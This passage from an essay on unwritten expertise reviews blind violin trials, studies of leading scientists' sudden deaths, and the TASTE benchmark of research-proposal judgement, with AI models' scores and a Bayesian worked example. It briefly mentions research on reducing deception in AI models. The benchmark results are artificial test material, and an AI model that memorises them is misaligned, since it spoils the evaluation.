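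Claudia Fritz, an acoustics researcher, and Joseph Curtin, a violin maker, led three blind trials of old and new violins. The first, *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), used two violins by Stradivari, one by his contemporary Guarneri del Gesù and three new ones. The old violins were worth $10 million, about 100 times as much as the new ones, according to Simply Statistics' *Evidence-based Music* (2012). The players wore dark goggles. In the later trials, soloists chose a violin for an imaginary concert tour, and audiences in Paris and New York judged violins.

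| Published | Who judged | Violins | What they preferred | Could they tell old from new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21 violinists | 3 old, 3 new | 13 chose a new violin to take home | Of 17 asked about their own choice, 3 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 had no idea |
| 2014 | 10 soloists | 6 old, 6 new | 6 chose a new violin | 31 guesses were right and 33 wrong |
| 2017 | 55 listeners in Paris, 82 in New York | 3 Stradivaris, 3 new | They generally preferred the new violins and thought they carried better in the hall | Not reliably |

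The least popular violin in the 2012 trial was a Stradivari. *Study shows even professional musicians can't tell old master violins from new* (2012) reports that many famous violinists had used it in concerts and recordings. National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012) quotes a participant who had expected to recognise the old violins. When he later read the comments he had made while playing, he thought it "hilarious how wrong" he had been.

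The trials were small, mainly because few owners will hand a fragile old violin to "blindfolded strangers". A trial with six violins can't show that new violins are better than old ones in general. The researchers complain in the Institut Jean Le Rond d'Alembert's *Preferences among Strads & New Violins* that much of the press misread the 2012 paper. Curtin, a member of the team, makes violins for a living, and another member works for a company that makes strings. The blinding limits how much this could have affected the players, but not how much it could have affected the choice of violins. Physics Today's *Professional violinists still can't distinguish a new instrument from a classic* (2014) says that the team began the soloist trial with 13 new and nine old violins and kept the six most popular of each. This selection was reasonable because the claim about Stradivari is that even the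 best modern makers can't match him.

*Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014) dismisses the soloists' attempts to tell old from new as a "30-second guessing game". Thirty seconds is very short, but the soloists also had two 75-minute sessions, one of them in a concert hall, to choose a violin for touring, and most chose a new one.

A more serious objection is that different methods have given different answers. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* points out that listeners favoured Stradivari in blind tests with recordings, where they could switch between violins as often as they liked. Its reasons for doubting live tests are that listeners forget how the last violin sounded and that one violin may be louder. These problems might explain why an audience missed a subtle difference. They explain less convincingly why audiences preferred the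 new violins, unless the new ones were just louder. Even then, a soloist may reasonably want a violin that people at the back can hear.

Violinists also disagree about what they like. In *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation*, 20 violinists ranked five violins under normal playing conditions. Seven players ranked one violin first, six chose another and five chose a third, but 12 ranked the same violin last. Players may agree more on which violin is bad than on which is best.

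Even if later trials showed that Stradivari's violins sound better, his knowledge would be only one possible reason. The wood has aged for three centuries, repairers have altered most of the violins, and owners had more reason to preserve the good ones. Stoel and Borman scanned five old violins and eight modern ones and found no significant difference in median density, but it varied less within the growth rings of the old wood. Stradivari might have chosen or treated his wood to get this effect, or it might have come from how the trees grew or from aging, without his knowing.

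There is currently little evidence of a gap between Stradivari and the best modern makers, so a lost secret may have nothing to explain. A beginner's violin would presumably do badly in the same trials, so the results don't imply that violin making takes no expertise. The trials suggest that modern makers are very good, but they can't show how much of those makers' knowledge is unwritten, because nobody in them tried to learn the craft from books.

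### When a leading scientist dies

A person's death can show what she contributed if it was unrelated to how her colleagues' work was going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with the co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, with papers in more-cited journals counting for more, and the decline lasted.

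Studying sudden deaths addresses several rival explanations. Such deaths don't happen mainly to scientists whose collaborators are about to run out of ideas, and the comparison group accounts for how careers normally slow down. The dead scientists' papers were still available, so the papers evidently didn't replace the scientists themselves.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found that the effect on collaborators depended more on how similar their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on distance or how close the working relationship had been. This fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of practical skill, such as knowing how to keep a difficult experiment running. If the collaborators had mainly lost practical skill, those who worked nearby should have suffered most.

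Many of those ideas would have come to the scientist only later, had she lived. Nobody knew them when she died, so they were not unrecorded knowledge. Her ability to come up with good ideas may have been partly unwritten. The study can't show whether a good interviewer could have got any of that ability onto paper, because nobody gave such a document to one group of collaborators and compared them with the rest. The collaborators may also have lost someone who introduced them to other people and read their drafts.

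Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later found that scientists who had not worked with the star published more in her field after she died, and that their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. So a scientist's death can hurt the people who relied on her, even if the field can continue without her.

### Choosing between research proposals

Scientists often say that knowing which projects are worth doing, or having good "taste", comes only with experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of this judgement for AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which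 one researcher, strongly confident after the discussion, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. An AI model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of pairs, and the worst on about 41 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match those labels on 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score from 40 to 60 per cent, so most of the models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

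The researchers may have unwritten expertise that models trained on text lack, or they may just share opinions that the models don't. Both explanations predict that the researchers will agree with one another more than the models agree with them, so even very high agreement can't show which is right. The researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If their mentors had taught them to like a certain kind of project, they would agree about it whether or not such projects work. In the same way, the dairy's graders could all agree that small wheels mature best and be wrong.

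At first, researchers who had not discussed a pair of proposals together agreed on 53 per cent of pairs, about what guessing would give. Among strongly confident researchers, the figure was 68 per cent after discussion. The 77 per cent applies only to those pairs that also had a large difference in scores. Baig and colleagues estimated it by comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion, so the agreement doesn't come from one researcher persuading another. It shows that the researchers' judgements have something in common, at least in the clearest cases.

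Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Those disagreements were about things already in writing. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. An experiment could show who was right about the technique, but not how much novelty ought to count.

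To find out whether the researchers have expertise, somebody would have to carry out both the proposals they liked and the ones they didn't, and see which produced better research. This would be expensive, so people have looked for substitutes. *TastyBench* measures a paper's value by how quickly it gathers citations. That avoids asking experts for their opinions directly, but researchers also cite what is fashionable. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested a better test for some technical problems, which is to ask people and models how to defeat a particular defence before they could know the answer, then compare their suggestions with the method that eventually worked.

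Experience can matter less than people expect when results are measured. In an Anthropic study of ten faults in AI models, such as deception, the best method AI agents developed reduced the faults more than experienced researchers' ideas did. The agents could try things out and measure the results, so they may not be better at judging an untested proposal, but the study shows why researchers' preferences are a poor substitute for results.

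Nobody has therefore shown yet whether some people are reliably better than others at research judgement. Until somebody does, there is no known difference in performance for unwritten expertise to explain.

### What a text-trained model can reveal

A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so testing one is a natural quick version of the documents-only test, though its successes are more informative than its failures.

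If a model succeeds at a task it wasn't specially trained on, the written record probably contains enough to do the task, at least for a reader who can put it together, though no single document may have the answer. Testing the model on unpublished results can help rule out memorization. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of such a test, in which a model predicts whether experiments will support various hypotheses. The 21 results came from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. A model that did well would have to work from general knowledge, but 21 results are too few to measure small differences in ability.

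Checking dates can help too. A critic of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that it claimed a model had memorised a paper that came out in December 2025, though the model was released that October.

As with the virology test, a model may also have learned the answers from material that experts wrote for its training. In that case, its correct answers would show only that the knowledge could be recorded.

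A failure is much harder to interpret. Fable 5 matched 48 per cent of the labels in TASTE with little reasoning and 60 per cent with the most. The written record was the same both times, so gaps in it can't explain the lower score. Models' preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points depending on which proposal came first. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also said that the models couldn't search the web and that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal.

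Part of the models' failure came from misunderstanding the task. Both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Guessing would get about half right, so this suggests that Fable 5 detected a difference between the proposals but chose the wrong one.

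Written guidance also helped. Fable 5 matched 46 per cent of the labels without guidance and 60 per cent with the researchers' scoring instructions. Its apparent lack of taste was therefore partly a lack of instructions, which fit easily in a document. Another model, Kimi K3, reached 66 per cent when it also saw examples of the researchers' preferences. But Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that improves this way has learned about the researchers' opinions, but not necessarily about research.

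The same caution applies to failures at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The models may have lacked unwritten knowledge of what Epoch considers good work. But they also tended to rely on their first attempts, and more written instructions might not fix that.

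When a model fails, a researcher can learn more by having experts write down what they think it is missing, giving it those notes, and testing it again on new cases, much as Cho and colleagues tested different rules for tutoring. If the model succeeds after reading two pages from an expert, those pages contained something it lacked or had not used. If it still fails, she can't conclude that the expertise is hard to write down, because the model may not have used the notes correctly.

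### Adding up the evidence

Most fields won't have a complete set of experiments, so people have to weigh whatever evidence there is. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

With some invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the researchers in a certain field have unrecorded expertise at choosing proposals. The odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Three senior researchers then each say that nobody can learn good taste from papers. Each would have a 60 per cent chance of saying this if the expertise exists and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Counting all three statements separately gives:

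0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 are a probability of about 87 per cent. But all three had the same supervisor, who said this to every student. Once one of them has said it, the other two will very probably say it as well, whether or not it is true. If the chance is 95 per cent when the expertise exists and 90 per cent when it doesn't, each further statement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06:

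0.25 × 3 × 1.06 × 1.06 ≈ 0.84

The probability is now about 46 per cent. Treating three repetitions of one opinion as separate evidence made an open question look nearly settled. The ten researchers in TASTE may be linked in a similar way, through their training. The violin trials are also linked, because any flaw in the methods Fritz and Curtin used each time would affect all three.

Suppose that in an experiment, senior researchers choose some proposals and equally able outsiders who have read everything in the field choose others. A separate team carries them all out without knowing who chose which, and the senior researchers' choices do better. If this result is five times as likely when the researchers have unrecorded expertise as when they don't, the odds that they have it rise to 0.84 × 5 = 4.2. The probability rises from 46 per cent to about 81 per cent, whereas a fourth student of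 the same supervisor would have raised it to about 47 per cent.
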